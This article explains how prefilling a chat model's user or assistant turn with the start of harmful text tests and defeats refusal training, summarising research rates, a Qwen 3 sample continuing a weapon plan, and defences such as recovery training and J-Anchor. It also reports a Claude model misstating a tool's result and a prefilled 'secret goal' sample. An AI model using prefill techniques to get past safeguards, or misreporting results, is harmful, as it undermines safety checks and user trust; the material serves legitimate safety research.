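# Prefilled user turns as a test of safety training in language models

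## Chat turns, role tags and prefilling

Prefilling the user's turn tests whether safety training affects what a chat model writes outside the assistant's role. Chat models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. Their developers train them to decline dangerous requests when they answer as the assistant, but the same network can also write the user's messages. A tester can give it a user message that breaks off partway through dangerous instructions and let it write the rest. If the model doesn't continue the dangerous material, the training has probably changed how it writes in general. If it does, the training may have changed only how it writes as the assistant.

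### From a conversation to one string of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps. Training a model for chat does not change this procedure. Language models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run downloadable models.

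Chat software represents a conversation as a list of messages. Each message, or turn, belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. The system turn usually comes first and contains instructions for how the model should act. Before the model can continue the list, a chat template has to convert it into a single string. The template is a fixed format that marks whose turn it is with a role tag, made up of a few special tokens, and closes each turn with an end-of-turn token.

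Chat formats can differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from Mistral-7B. Zephyr-7B's format puts a tag with the speaker's role before each message. Mistral-7B-Instruct's format has only a pair of markers around the user's message, and whatever follows the closing marker counts as the assistant's. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models perform drastically worse. A tester who uses another model's template, or none, therefore learns little about how the model handles user turns in its own format.

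In a harmless transcript, the system's turn might ask for helpful answers and the user's turn might read: "My bread came out flat. I let the dough rise for an hour in a cold kitchen. What went wrong?" The software normally adds the end-of-turn token after the question mark, then the tag that opens the assistant's turn. In the chats used for training, a reply follows that tag, so the most likely next tokens begin a reply, such as an explanation that dough rises slowly in the cold and an hour was too short.

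If the same string is cut after the words "for an hour", the last role tag is the user's and no end-of-turn token has closed the turn. The most likely next tokens therefore continue the question. The model might write that the kitchen was cold, or name the oven temperature, and then ask for help. It does the same calculation with the same parameters in both cases, and only the string is different.

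The test deliberately makes a model continue the user's message. In its guide, Hugging Face warns developers about a milder, accidental version of this. If they forget to add the assistant's tag, the model may "do something strange", such as continuing the user's message instead of replying.

The model also predicts when a turn ends. At every step it gives the end-of-turn token some probability, and the program running the model normally stops when the model generates that token. If the program ignored the token, the model would write the next role tag and the next speaker's message, and could continue writing both sides of an invented conversation. A model that is continuing a user's message can therefore end that message and begin to answer it. A harmless sentence after that switch belongs to the assistant's turn, so it isn't evidence of how the model writes the user's turn.

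### What a prefill fixes

A prefill is text placed at the start of a turn, which the model must continue as if that speaker had written it. Write *c* for the context (everything before the turn), *r* for the role tag, and y₁, …, yₖ for the tokens of the prefill. The next token then comes from the distribution

P(yₖ₊₁ | *c*, *r*, y₁, …, yₖ)

The program adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the step with k + 1 in place of k. The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it. Ordinary generation starts at k = 0, with an empty turn, so the model chooses every token in it.

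The tester chooses the context *c*, the role tag *r* and the prefix, with *r* matching whichever turn is being prefilled, the assistant's or the user's. Nothing in the string distinguishes tokens the tester typed from tokens the model produced earlier. An assistant's turn normally follows a user's request, while a user's turn can open the conversation, so a comparison of the two prefills usually changes *c* as well as *r*.

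Developers have mostly prefilled the assistant's turn, for routine purposes. Anthropic's guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique for skipping preambles, forcing a reply into a data format such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. An example in *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's developer interface, shows how much a few prefilled words can constrain a model's reply. The user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the Sun, and the assistant's turn is prefilled with "The best answer is (". Almost all the probability for the next token then lies on the letters of the options.

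Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hugging Face notes that prefilling the visible answer closes the reasoning section before generation starts, so the model cannot reason there first. That could affect how often the model abandons a harmful prefix in its own turn. A tester can instead prefill the reasoning section, which leaves it open. According to its 2025 documentation, Anthropic allowed prefilling only with extended thinking, its name for such reasoning, switched off.

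### Base models, post-training and refusal

Chat models start out as base models, which developers train only to predict text such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The paper calls these simulated characters personas, and a persona here means the traits, style and apparent aims that the model gives to a speaker. A base model has no speaker of its own, but it can already serve as a crude assistant if the input looks like a transcript with a helpful assistant in it. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that opened with fourteen sample conversations for this purpose. The same model would continue the user's lines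 just as readily.

Post-training turns a base model into a helpful and harmless assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues, adjusting its parameters to make helpful and accurate replies from the assistant more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the methods for Claude Opus 4.6 included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of replies steer the training, and a variant in which an AI system supplies the judgments. The training signal usually falls on the assistant's tokens and not on the user's. But the model uses the same parameters for every speaker, so training the assistant can also change the lines the model writes for the user. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

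The most visible product of this training is refusal, in which the assistant declines a request and often gives a reason. The model generates a refusal in the same way as any other continuation. Post-training makes the assistant more likely to begin its turn by declining after a dangerous request, but it does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to comply. When Anthropic measures dangerous capabilities, it also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the harmlessness training, and counts the best score that any version reaches. A harmful prefill occupies the place where a refusal would normally appear. The model can still change direction afterwards, and a continuation that abandons the harmful text and returns to harmless content is a reversal.

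When a model continues a prefill without reversing course, this is weaker evidence of bad intent than it appears. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a reply by Claude Opus 4 began with a prefilled private thought about keeping a goal secret. The model named the goal as making paperclips, then gave the user a benign answer. Paperclips are common in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training rewarded such a goal. They think the network supplied a secret that fit the kind of AI character the prefix implied. This is one interpretation of one sample, but the same caution applies to prefilled user turns. A continuation shows what text the model predicts after the prefix, which can be very different from what it would write without one.

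### Who can run the test

Nobody can run the prefilled-user-turn test in an ordinary chat product, because the product closes each message a person types, opens the assistant's turn and stops when that turn ends. A message that breaks off mid-sentence gets a reply, often a question about what the person meant to say.

Developers who use a company's API have more control, but often not enough to have the model continue an unfinished user message. Anthropic's API takes a list of user and assistant messages, merges consecutive messages from the same speaker, and has the model generate the next message. If the list ends with a user message, the next message is the assistant's, and the API has no option to leave the user's message open. An API that accepted a raw string and applied no template would allow this, but providers have been moving away from raw text. Anthropic, for example, has a guide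 for developers migrating from its older Text Completions API.

Anthropic has been withdrawing the ability to prefill the assistant's turn on Claude. The change began with Claude Opus 4.6, which launched without the feature on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. In that model's system card, Anthropic called partial-turn prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Developers can still submit an invented history of complete turns, and Anthropic found Opus 4.6 less vulnerable to misuse by that route than other models, though not immune. The restriction now covers Claude 4.6 and all later models, as well as Claude Mythos Preview. On these models, a request that ends with a partly written assistant message returns an error message that the conversation must end with a user message, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. Anthropic makes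 a narrow exception for retrying an interrupted response on another model.

That leaves two older models on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, and Opus 4.5 is due to retire on January 22, 2027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026. Outside researchers can still test how a Claude model continues a harmful prefix in its own turn, but only on models from 2025. They cannot use this interface to compare that with how the model continues a prefix in the user's turn.

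Developers can run both halves on their own models, and Anthropic does sample the user's turn. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists "user sampling" among its methods, in which researchers let the model continue a user's turn, supposedly bringing out its prediction of what a user would say. In one case, a software tool had returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The researchers then sampled the user's next message and got lines such as "hmm, are you sure?". They took this doubt as evidence that the model had registered its own report as false. The case involved no harmful prefix, but it shows that text sampled in the user's turn can carry information about the model that the assistant's turn leaves out.

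Everyone else needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. Whoever runs such a model controls the entire input string, including the role tags and the point where it stops. By default, Hugging Face's standard text-generation tool opens a new assistant turn after a user's message, so a tester who doesn't override this would measure ordinary refusal. Open-weight models may also have had lighter safety training than closed ones, so their results may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT. The direct evidence is a handful of samples from two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it addresses only whether a model still backs away from a harmful prefix when that prefix is in the user's turn.

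## What two open-weight models did with a harmful user turn

Those samples come from an exploratory 2026 essay about whether the assistant persona takes over a whole chat model. Its author had Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 4 31B continue unfinished user messages, and reports that Qwen 3 continued dangerous text much more reliably in the user's turn than in the assistant's. Qwen 3 also had a weak tendency to add a disclaimer in which the user claims to be only curious or not to mean the harmful text. Gemma 4 mostly failed to write as a user at all, even when the message was harmless.

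The essay contains five continuations of a user's turn, including one from an older Qwen model. Only one of the five starts from a harmful prefix. The author summarizes the other harmful user turns but does not quote them.

### Privilege and dominance

In the essay's terms, a model privileges the assistant persona if it treats that persona differently from the others it can write. The difference can be modest. For example, the model might keep the assistant's character steady under pressure that would change another speaker's, or need a much longer introduction to write anyone else as precisely. It might also have internal mechanisms that it uses only for assistant text.

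Dominance is a stronger form of privilege, in which the assistant persona displaces the others or spreads into their text. The author imagines a model writing a lost scene of *The Godfather* in which the gangsters keep stopping to disavow violence because the assistant's traits have overgeneralized. A dominant assistant could also leave the model unable to write anyone else, so that other speakers' lines become crude or incoherent, which the author calls vestigial regression. Both of these would be visible in a prefilled user turn, but two further forms would be harder to see there. The model might spend much of its computation during the user's message preparing the assistant's reply, or the assistant's intentions might influence what the user says, as in a coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues reported.

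Without post-training, there would be little reason to expect any of this. The model predicts the user's words in the same way as the assistant's, and the user it predicts is a persona too. When the author gave Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct an empty user turn, it wrote a request for a Python program that generates random passwords, with a bulleted list of requirements. When the author had it respond to a user who wrote "Hello", it greeted the user and offered help. The author notes that the users models predict are typically adults and often software engineers.

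Post-training gives two reasons to expect a difference. It focuses on the assistant's tokens, and it trains models to stay in the assistant's role when something in the conversation would pull them out of it. Developers include this training because people use such cues to get around safeguards. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as eliciting and refining one character among many. The user is the easiest of the other characters to test, since every chat has one.

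The author is interested in AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have feelings or interests that matter morally. Researchers who investigate it often interview the assistant. If the assistant persona dominates a model, its answers are more likely to hold across different conversations, and it makes more sense to treat its perspective as the model's. If it doesn't, the predicted user and the assistant may deserve the same degree of concern. The author therefore designed the tests as a quick check of how far the assistant persona had spread, not as a measure of how dangerous the models are.

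### Why the author chose dangerous instructions

Most of the assistant's traits are poor evidence that its persona dominates the model, because many users also have traits such as writing politely and organizing questions into lists. Harmlessness is more useful because it is one of the traits developers train hardest, and a person describing a violent plan rarely stops partway and refuses to continue. A user turn that did this would be a clear sign of the persona's dominance. The author mentions insults about a person's heritage as another possible test, but published no sample of that kind.

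According to the author, models that receive the start of dangerous instructions in the assistant's turn often reverse course. If reversals were common there but not in the user's turn, that would be evidence against dominance, at least for this trait. It would still be privilege, because the model would preserve the assistant's character but not the user's.

### Qwen 3 kept writing as a user

A one-line system message described the model as a helpful assistant. The user's first message followed and broke off partway through. The system message gave no information about the user, so the model had to infer from the unfinished message what kind of person was writing.

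In a harmless comparison, the prefix was a message in simplified English, with many small words missing. The user wanted to find out whether a computer had pip, the standard program for installing Python packages, and how to install it if not. Qwen 3 continued the message in much the same style. It listed three computers the user supposedly had, with different operating systems and versions of Python, asked what to do about error messages and ended with thanks.

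The author found this continuation slightly more assistant-like than the opening. The author also had the impression that Qwen 3 makes fewer typos and grammatical mistakes than the user it is imitating, but allowed that they might have imagined this. The neat list of computers fits that impression, though people who ask for technical help do write such lists. Qwen 3 could also write in a child's voice, so regardless of how it handles harmful text, it can keep writing as a user who sounds unlike the assistant for several paragraphs.

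In the harmful sample, the user announces a plan to build a deadly weapon and breaks off while starting to explain it. Qwen 3 completed the sentence in keeping with the plan, then had the user ask for help making the weapon more destructive. The user next tries to work out the design but is unsure about several parts. In the disclaimer that follows, the user acknowledges that such weapons do great damage in real life and claims to be "just curious about the theory". After more questions, the sample ends with the user still thinking about how the weapon would work.

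The disclaimer gives the user a more innocent motive, but it is not a reversal, because the user asks about the weapon both before and after it. The author suggests that safety training may have made the user's text slightly more like the assistant's, but judges that the effect is not large. Other explanations are possible, including some that don't involve safety training.

The author saw a more persistent trend in the style of Qwen 3's user text. When Qwen 3 reasons between special markers before answering as the assistant, it tends to open with "Okay", occasionally writes "hmm" and works through the problem in the first person. It wrote the same way in the user's turn, outside the markers, while still speaking as a person asking for help. The author takes this as a sign that a habit from the assistant's turn has spread.

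In the harmful sample, one paragraph opens with "Okay" and a later one with "Hmm". The message about pip has neither, so only one of the two published Qwen 3 samples supports the trend. The claim of curiosity comes between the "Okay" and "Hmm" paragraphs, so it may have come with the reasoning style. The sample doesn't show whether Qwen 3 would have written the claim in a message that sounded like an ordinary user throughout.

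### Gemma 4 mostly failed to write a user

The author gave Gemma 4 the same system message but had difficulty getting it to produce user text. It typically either repeated a single token endlessly or soon began to write as the assistant. The essay has one example of each, and both start from a harmless complaint. In one, the user says they have a problem and begins a new sentence with "I". Gemma 4 continued by repeating "own" until the sample ended.

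The other prefix was the same but lacked the final "I". Gemma 4 opened a reasoning section, left it empty and wrote a reply offering to help, with a numbered list asking what the situation was, what the user had tried and what outcome they wanted. Gemma 4 had not generated the tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, so the role tags attribute this reply to the user, although it reads like the assistant's.

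The missing word may explain the difference between the two samples. "I have a problem." could be a complete message, which in a chat is followed by a reply. A message that stops after "I" is unfinished, so Gemma 4 would have had to write as the user to continue it sensibly, and in that sample it could not.

The author attributes these failures to more intensive post-training at Google and sees them as likely vestigial regression, but this is a guess. The author did not measure the amount of post-training, and the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Endless repetition can also result from sampling settings, such as always picking the most probable token, and the essay does not report those settings. Heavy post-training doesn't always have this effect. When Anthropic sampled the user's turn from Claude Opus 4.6, it got short, natural replies that read like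 a doubtful user's.

Neither of Gemma 4's failures is a refusal, because the samples contained nothing dangerous to turn away from. A tester who counted only harmful continuations could give such a model a perfect score, even though it would be no better at continuing a user's complaint about a broken printer. The slide into the assistant's voice is some evidence of dominance, since a model that had largely lost the ability to write in other voices would do the same, but it doesn't show whether harmlessness training affects the user's turn.

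### How much the comparison supports

The main finding therefore applies only to Qwen 3, which continued harmful text more reliably in the user's turn than in the assistant's. The essay gives neither rate. It also doesn't include a sample of Qwen 3 continuing a harmful prefix in the assistant's turn, so readers can examine only what it wrote in the user's turn. They don't know how many continuations the author generated, or whether the prefixes in the two turns were equally dangerous.

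A difference in a small number of samples can look convincing and still be due to chance. Suppose a tester generated ten continuations of the user turn and ten of the assistant turn, and eight of the user continuations were harmful but only four of the assistant ones. If those twenty results were shuffled randomly between the two turns, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. A weak tendency is even harder to establish. If Qwen 3 added a disclaimer to one harmful message in twenty, a tester who generated ten messages would see no disclaimers about 60% of the time. The author may have seen many more samples, and a large gap would show up quickly, but readers can't check this from the essay.

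Even an exact count would not show that safety training caused the disclaimers. Testing that would require giving the same prefixes to Qwen 3's base model. If the users it wrote claimed to be curious just as often, the disclaimers probably come from the pretraining text. If they did so less often, post-training is the more likely source, though not necessarily the part that concerns safety. The author did not make this comparison for either the disclaimers or the reasoning style.

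The user and assistant turns also call for different kinds of text. An assistant that continues dangerous instructions gives information to somebody who wants it. The author describes Qwen 3's user text as potentially harmful instructions, but the published sample is mostly questions, with a few tentative guesses. After completing the sentence it was given, Qwen 3 immediately asked for help, as chatbot users usually do. A grader would call this continuation harmful if the standard were whether it stayed on a dangerous subject, but might not if the standard were whether it would help somebody build a weapon. If the author judged the user's text by the first standard and the assistant's by the second, the grading could explain some of the gap.

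Harmlessness training also gives a model little reason to avoid such questions in the user's turn. The assistant can only learn to decline dangerous requests if users make them in the training conversations, so a model trained on many such conversations should expect some users to ask about weapons and to keep asking. When Qwen 3 continues such a request, it may be predicting users well. A stricter test would be a user turn that gives complete and accurate instructions, because people rarely explain to a chatbot what they already know how to do.

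If the gap is real, Qwen 3 treats the two speakers differently, which is evidence of privilege. It is also evidence against the narrower claim of dominance, since the user kept so little of the assistant's harmlessness. Overall, the author concludes that these models' other personas tend to be at least somewhat assistant-like, and that the assistant is quite possibly privileged to a significant degree. The first conclusion rests mainly on Qwen 3's reasoning style, visible in the harmful sample, and on Gemma 4's failures. The disclaimers add little, since the author considers them a weak effect. The author also calls the exploration cursory and regards the wider question as unsettled.

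Nobody appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. The closest research concerns other signs that the assistant persona is special. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G, 2026) studies how post-trained models recognize their own writing across personas, with the assistant as a reference point. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines several models, including Qwen 3 32B, for patterns of internal activity that correspond to different characters. It describes the helpful assistant as the identity such models typically default to. That makes it more plausible that the assistant persona is privileged in some way in Qwen 3, but a model with this default could still write a user who carries on with a dangerous plan.

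The author warns against extending the results to Claude or GPT. People who download an open-weight model can adapt it to their own purposes, and they bear much of the responsibility for what it does. A company that sells access to its own model risks liability for harmful output, so the author expects it to train the assistant persona more heavily, making that persona more privileged. If that is right, a commercial model might reverse course in a user's turn where Qwen 3 did not. It might also write user turns as poorly as Gemma 4 did, and then the test would reveal little about its harmlessness.

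## Why a model does or does not turn back in its own turn

The essay *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, which includes the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 samples, says that a prefilled assistant "will often reverse course" but doesn't give a rate. Researchers have measured how often other open-weight models do this, and without added defences those models usually continue the harmful text in more than half of cases. Whether a model turns back depends partly on the length of the prefix and on whether its training included such situations.

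### Continuing and refusing

Instructions usually continue once they have begun. For example, a recipe that has reached its second step almost always has a third. In an ordinary chat, this tendency to continue rarely conflicts with the learned tendency to refuse, because the assistant's turn starts empty. After a harmful prefix, the model has to interrupt text that the role tag attributes to the assistant in order to refuse.

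Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, traced these tendencies to different parts of the network. They studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct under a related attack that also exploits the tendency to continue. They looked at attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens while the model computes the next one. A model of this size has roughly a thousand heads, and only a few had much influence on whether it refused. The researchers set the output of each of these few heads to zero and counted harmful answers. They classed a head as a safety head if harmful answers became more common without it, and as a continuation head if harmful answers became rarer.

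They then made the safety heads stronger. Multiplying the output of three of them by five cut harmful answers from Llama 2 from 58% to 16% on one set of requests, and strengthening the continuation heads had the opposite effect. Their defence runs the model three times for every token: once normally, once with stronger safety heads and once with stronger continuation heads. Each run gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the program combines them:

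*z* = *z*(normal) + α · [*z*(safety) − *z*(continuation)]

A larger α pushes the choice further towards refusal. Because three runs are slow, the researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate the result in one run. They generated at most 32 tokens per answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that turn back later.

### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

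In 2024, researchers found that the learned tendency to refuse was concentrated at the very start of the assistant's turn. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with their base models on harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. At each position *k* in an answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

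D(*k*) = Σ P_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁) · log [P_chat(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁) / P_base(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁)]

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the harmful answer, and the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so the chat model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as a model with no safety training did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

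A few opening tokens can be enough to make a model look safe. Without any prefix, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers prefilled its answer with the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining, so safety training only had to make those opening words likely.

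The product rule for a continuation's probability shows what this leaves unprotected. If *h* is a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token, then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) · P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

If training drives the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one, the model never gives the harmful answer on its own, so it passes an ordinary safety test. But a tester who supplies *h*₁ gets the rest every time. Real models are less extreme. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers 0% of the time when its turn started empty, 42% when it started with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% when it started with forty.

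Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to how developers trained these models. In some of the training, the model imitated answers written by people, who seldom begin a reply with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself and receives a score for each. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

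### Practising the recovery

The obvious remedy is to supply that practice. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples from a dangerous request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. In each, the assistant's turn starts with the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer and then switches abruptly to the refusal. The result is not coherent prose, which is why such examples hardly ever arise in ordinary training data. Half of the time *k* was zero, giving an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to minimize

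α · E[−log P(*r* | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(*y*′ | *x*′)]

The first term rewards refusing after a harmful start. In the second, *x*′ is a harmless request and *y*′ is the original model's answer to it, so this term preserves the model's normal behavior. With α at 0.2, the harmful rate after prefixes of 5 to 40 tokens fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's general quality fell only slightly, with judges preferring its answers to a reference model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

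Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same training method to a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in *SafeThinker* and got an even larger effect. Before the training, the model gave harmful continuations in 81.5%, 78.8% and 68.5% of cases after prefixes of 10, 20 and 40 tokens. Afterwards, the rate was 0.6% at all three lengths. The pre-training decline with longer prefixes is the reverse of the pattern in Llama 2. A longer prefix gives the model more text to be consistent with, but it can also make the harm more obvious.

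Both tests stayed within the 100 tokens that the training covered. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used harmful prefixes of 500 tokens. The ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B then refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, so the effect of the training carried over only partly to longer prefixes. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that changed the subject without apologizing or that turned back later.

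The training is also easy to undo by accident. After 50 more training steps on harmless instructions, the same recovery-trained model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Developers often fine-tune open-weight models in this way, so a version in use may turn back far less often than the one its maker tested.

Changing the order of the training examples can also make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order with the standard one in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaged over three models, the staged order raised a measure of how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer from 3.3 to 9.0 between positions 20 and 100. The models also resisted harmful prefixes better.

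### Several routes to refusal

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) starts from a different weakness. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, the list of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. A simple way to find this direction is to subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If researchers remove this direction, many models stop refusing, even though other directions also carry information about refusal. Coalson and Hong call such a system fail-open because the failure of one part disables the whole safeguard.

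Their method makes the model build spare routes, in rounds. In each round they find the direction on which refusal currently depends and add it to a list. They then remove every direction on the list from the activations while the model processes harmful requests. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, an activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

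The researchers trained the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests while its known ways of refusing were blocked, so it had to find another. They also kept its answers to 4,700 harmless requests close to the originals. They repeated this for ten rounds and kept the version that resisted attacks best on a separate set of requests.

They then prefilled the assistant's turn with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer. Averaged over five models and all prefix lengths, harmful completions fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5%, while Llama 3 8B still produced harmful completions 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. By subtraction, the remaining model, Llama 2 7B, must have averaged between about 5% and 25%.

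The result for Llama 3 8B is informative because the method otherwise worked well on it. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions at once and gave the model harmful requests without a prefix, it complied with only 1% of them. Yet a few words at the start of its turn were enough to get it to comply. A likely reason is that all the refusals in its training began at the first token of the turn. The model had learned many ways to start refusing but had no practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through. Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B that practice and got a compliance rate of 0.6%, although they used different requests and prefixes. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training with prefills.

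Recovery training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The same comparison included tests of recovery-trained versions of the five models on 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about "killing" a computer program. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of these before recovery training, 26% after it, and 92% with the fail-closed method. The effect varied by model, and Qwen2.5 14B answered slightly more of the prompts after recovery training than before. A high reversal rate can therefore be partly due to a model's general tendency to refuse too readily.

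### Where refusal breaks inside the network

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that a model can continue a harmful prefix even when its activations still mark the request as harmful. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to recognize harmful requests from the last token of the user's message. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative prefix cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The requests the model complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

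The high score is partly guaranteed because the model computes those activations before it reaches the assistant's turn, so the prefix cannot change them. But the score does show that the model complied with some requests it had recognized as harmful. Recognition still had some influence when the prefix was weaker. In a test of 70 requests, of which 41 ended in refusal and 29 in compliance, a higher harm score made refusal somewhat more likely.

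Kwon next strengthened the signal for harm at different places in the prefix and the 18 tokens after it, to find the point at which refusal fails. Strengthening it over the first half of this stretch brought refusals back to 42%, as much as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it over the second half, when the model was already committed to the answer, brought back only 6%, even at double strength.

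A fuller correction worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, then added that difference to the activations during the first half of the response. Refusals rose to 74% on requests not used in the measurement, while a random change of the same size produced no refusals. The model could therefore still refuse after a harmful start if its activations were shifted toward refusal early enough.

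The last experiment tested what keeps the model from turning back. Kwon stopped the model from attending to the prefix while it generated its first nine tokens. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, but were only 1% when Kwon instead removed an equal amount of attention to other tokens. Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and the control again made no difference. A larger base model, with 7 billion parameters, gave a similar result.

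The prefix works mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, since it works the same way in a model that never learned to refuse. Safety training adds a weaker tendency to refuse. When Kwon weakened the prefix's influence, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Most of these experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters, and larger models kept more of their refusals. After the same prefix, Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24% of harmful requests, and Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 15%.

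A model's ordinary tendency to continue text should apply whoever is speaking, so a harmful prefix in the user's turn should have a similar effect to one in the model's own turn. It is unclear how much of the model's learned tendency to refuse is also present in the user's turn.

### Opening the assistant's turn again

Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the role tag can bring refusal back. Their defence, Any-Depth Alignment, uses the fact that chat models learn to decide whether to refuse at a particular point, immediately after the tag that opens the assistant's turn. When the software inserts that tag again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model makes the decision again, now with the harmful text as evidence in addition to the request.

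In the simpler version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the assistant's tag to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the answer. If not, it deletes the copy and continues the original answer. This requires no training. On Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of harmful prefix, where the ordinary model almost never refused, the method produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens without the method, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens.

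The other version generates no extra text. The software inserts the tag, reads the model's activations at that point and passes them to a probe trained on harmful and harmless conversations. If the probe detects harm, the software stops the answer. On Gemma 2 9B this caught at least 99.7% of the harmful answers in every set. Probes that read the activations at the most recent word of the answer were much less accurate. Harm was easiest to detect at the assistant's tag, and other special tokens from the chat template also worked better than an ordinary line break.

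An unfinished user message contains no assistant tag, so it lacks the cue that most reliably brings out refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested only the assistant's turn, and refusal may have other triggers. But their result is a reason to expect fewer reversals in the user's turn than in the assistant's, even if the model recognizes the harm equally well in both.

The method works as a safeguard only where a company controls the software, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the extra tag. The method can also block harmless answers. Zhang and colleagues reported few such errors on Gemma 2 9B, but another team tested both versions of the method on the newer Gemma 4 E4B, using a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The model refused 38% of them with one version and 60% with the other, compared with 12% on its own.

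### Restoring the state before the prefix

That team was Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), who also developed their own defence in *J-Anchor*. They first tracked a model's activations as it read a harmful prefix token by token. They used the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely later on. They defined a refusal signal from words such as "sorry" and "unable", and a harmfulness signal from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They set the zero point of each signal to its average over 500 harmless requests.

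The harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong at the assistant's role tag, before the prefix began, and weakened during the prefix, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefix, it had fallen to the level of harmless text, while the harmfulness signal was still above that level. This agrees with Kwon's finding that the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it, and adds that the tendency to refuse fades gradually.

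J-Anchor uses the role tag as a record of how the model responded to the request before anyone put words in its mouth. At that token, the software reads the refusal signal *z*_R and the harmfulness signal *z*_H. If neither is clearly above the level for harmless requests, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise it sets a target:

*z** = ρ · max(*z*_R, *z*_H)

The constant ρ was 2 or 3, depending on the model. At every token of the prefix, the software compares the current refusal signal with the target and adds back whatever is missing. While the model generates the rest of the answer, the software steps in only if the signal falls below its original level at the role tag. (The method does this separately for several refusal directions and at many layers.)

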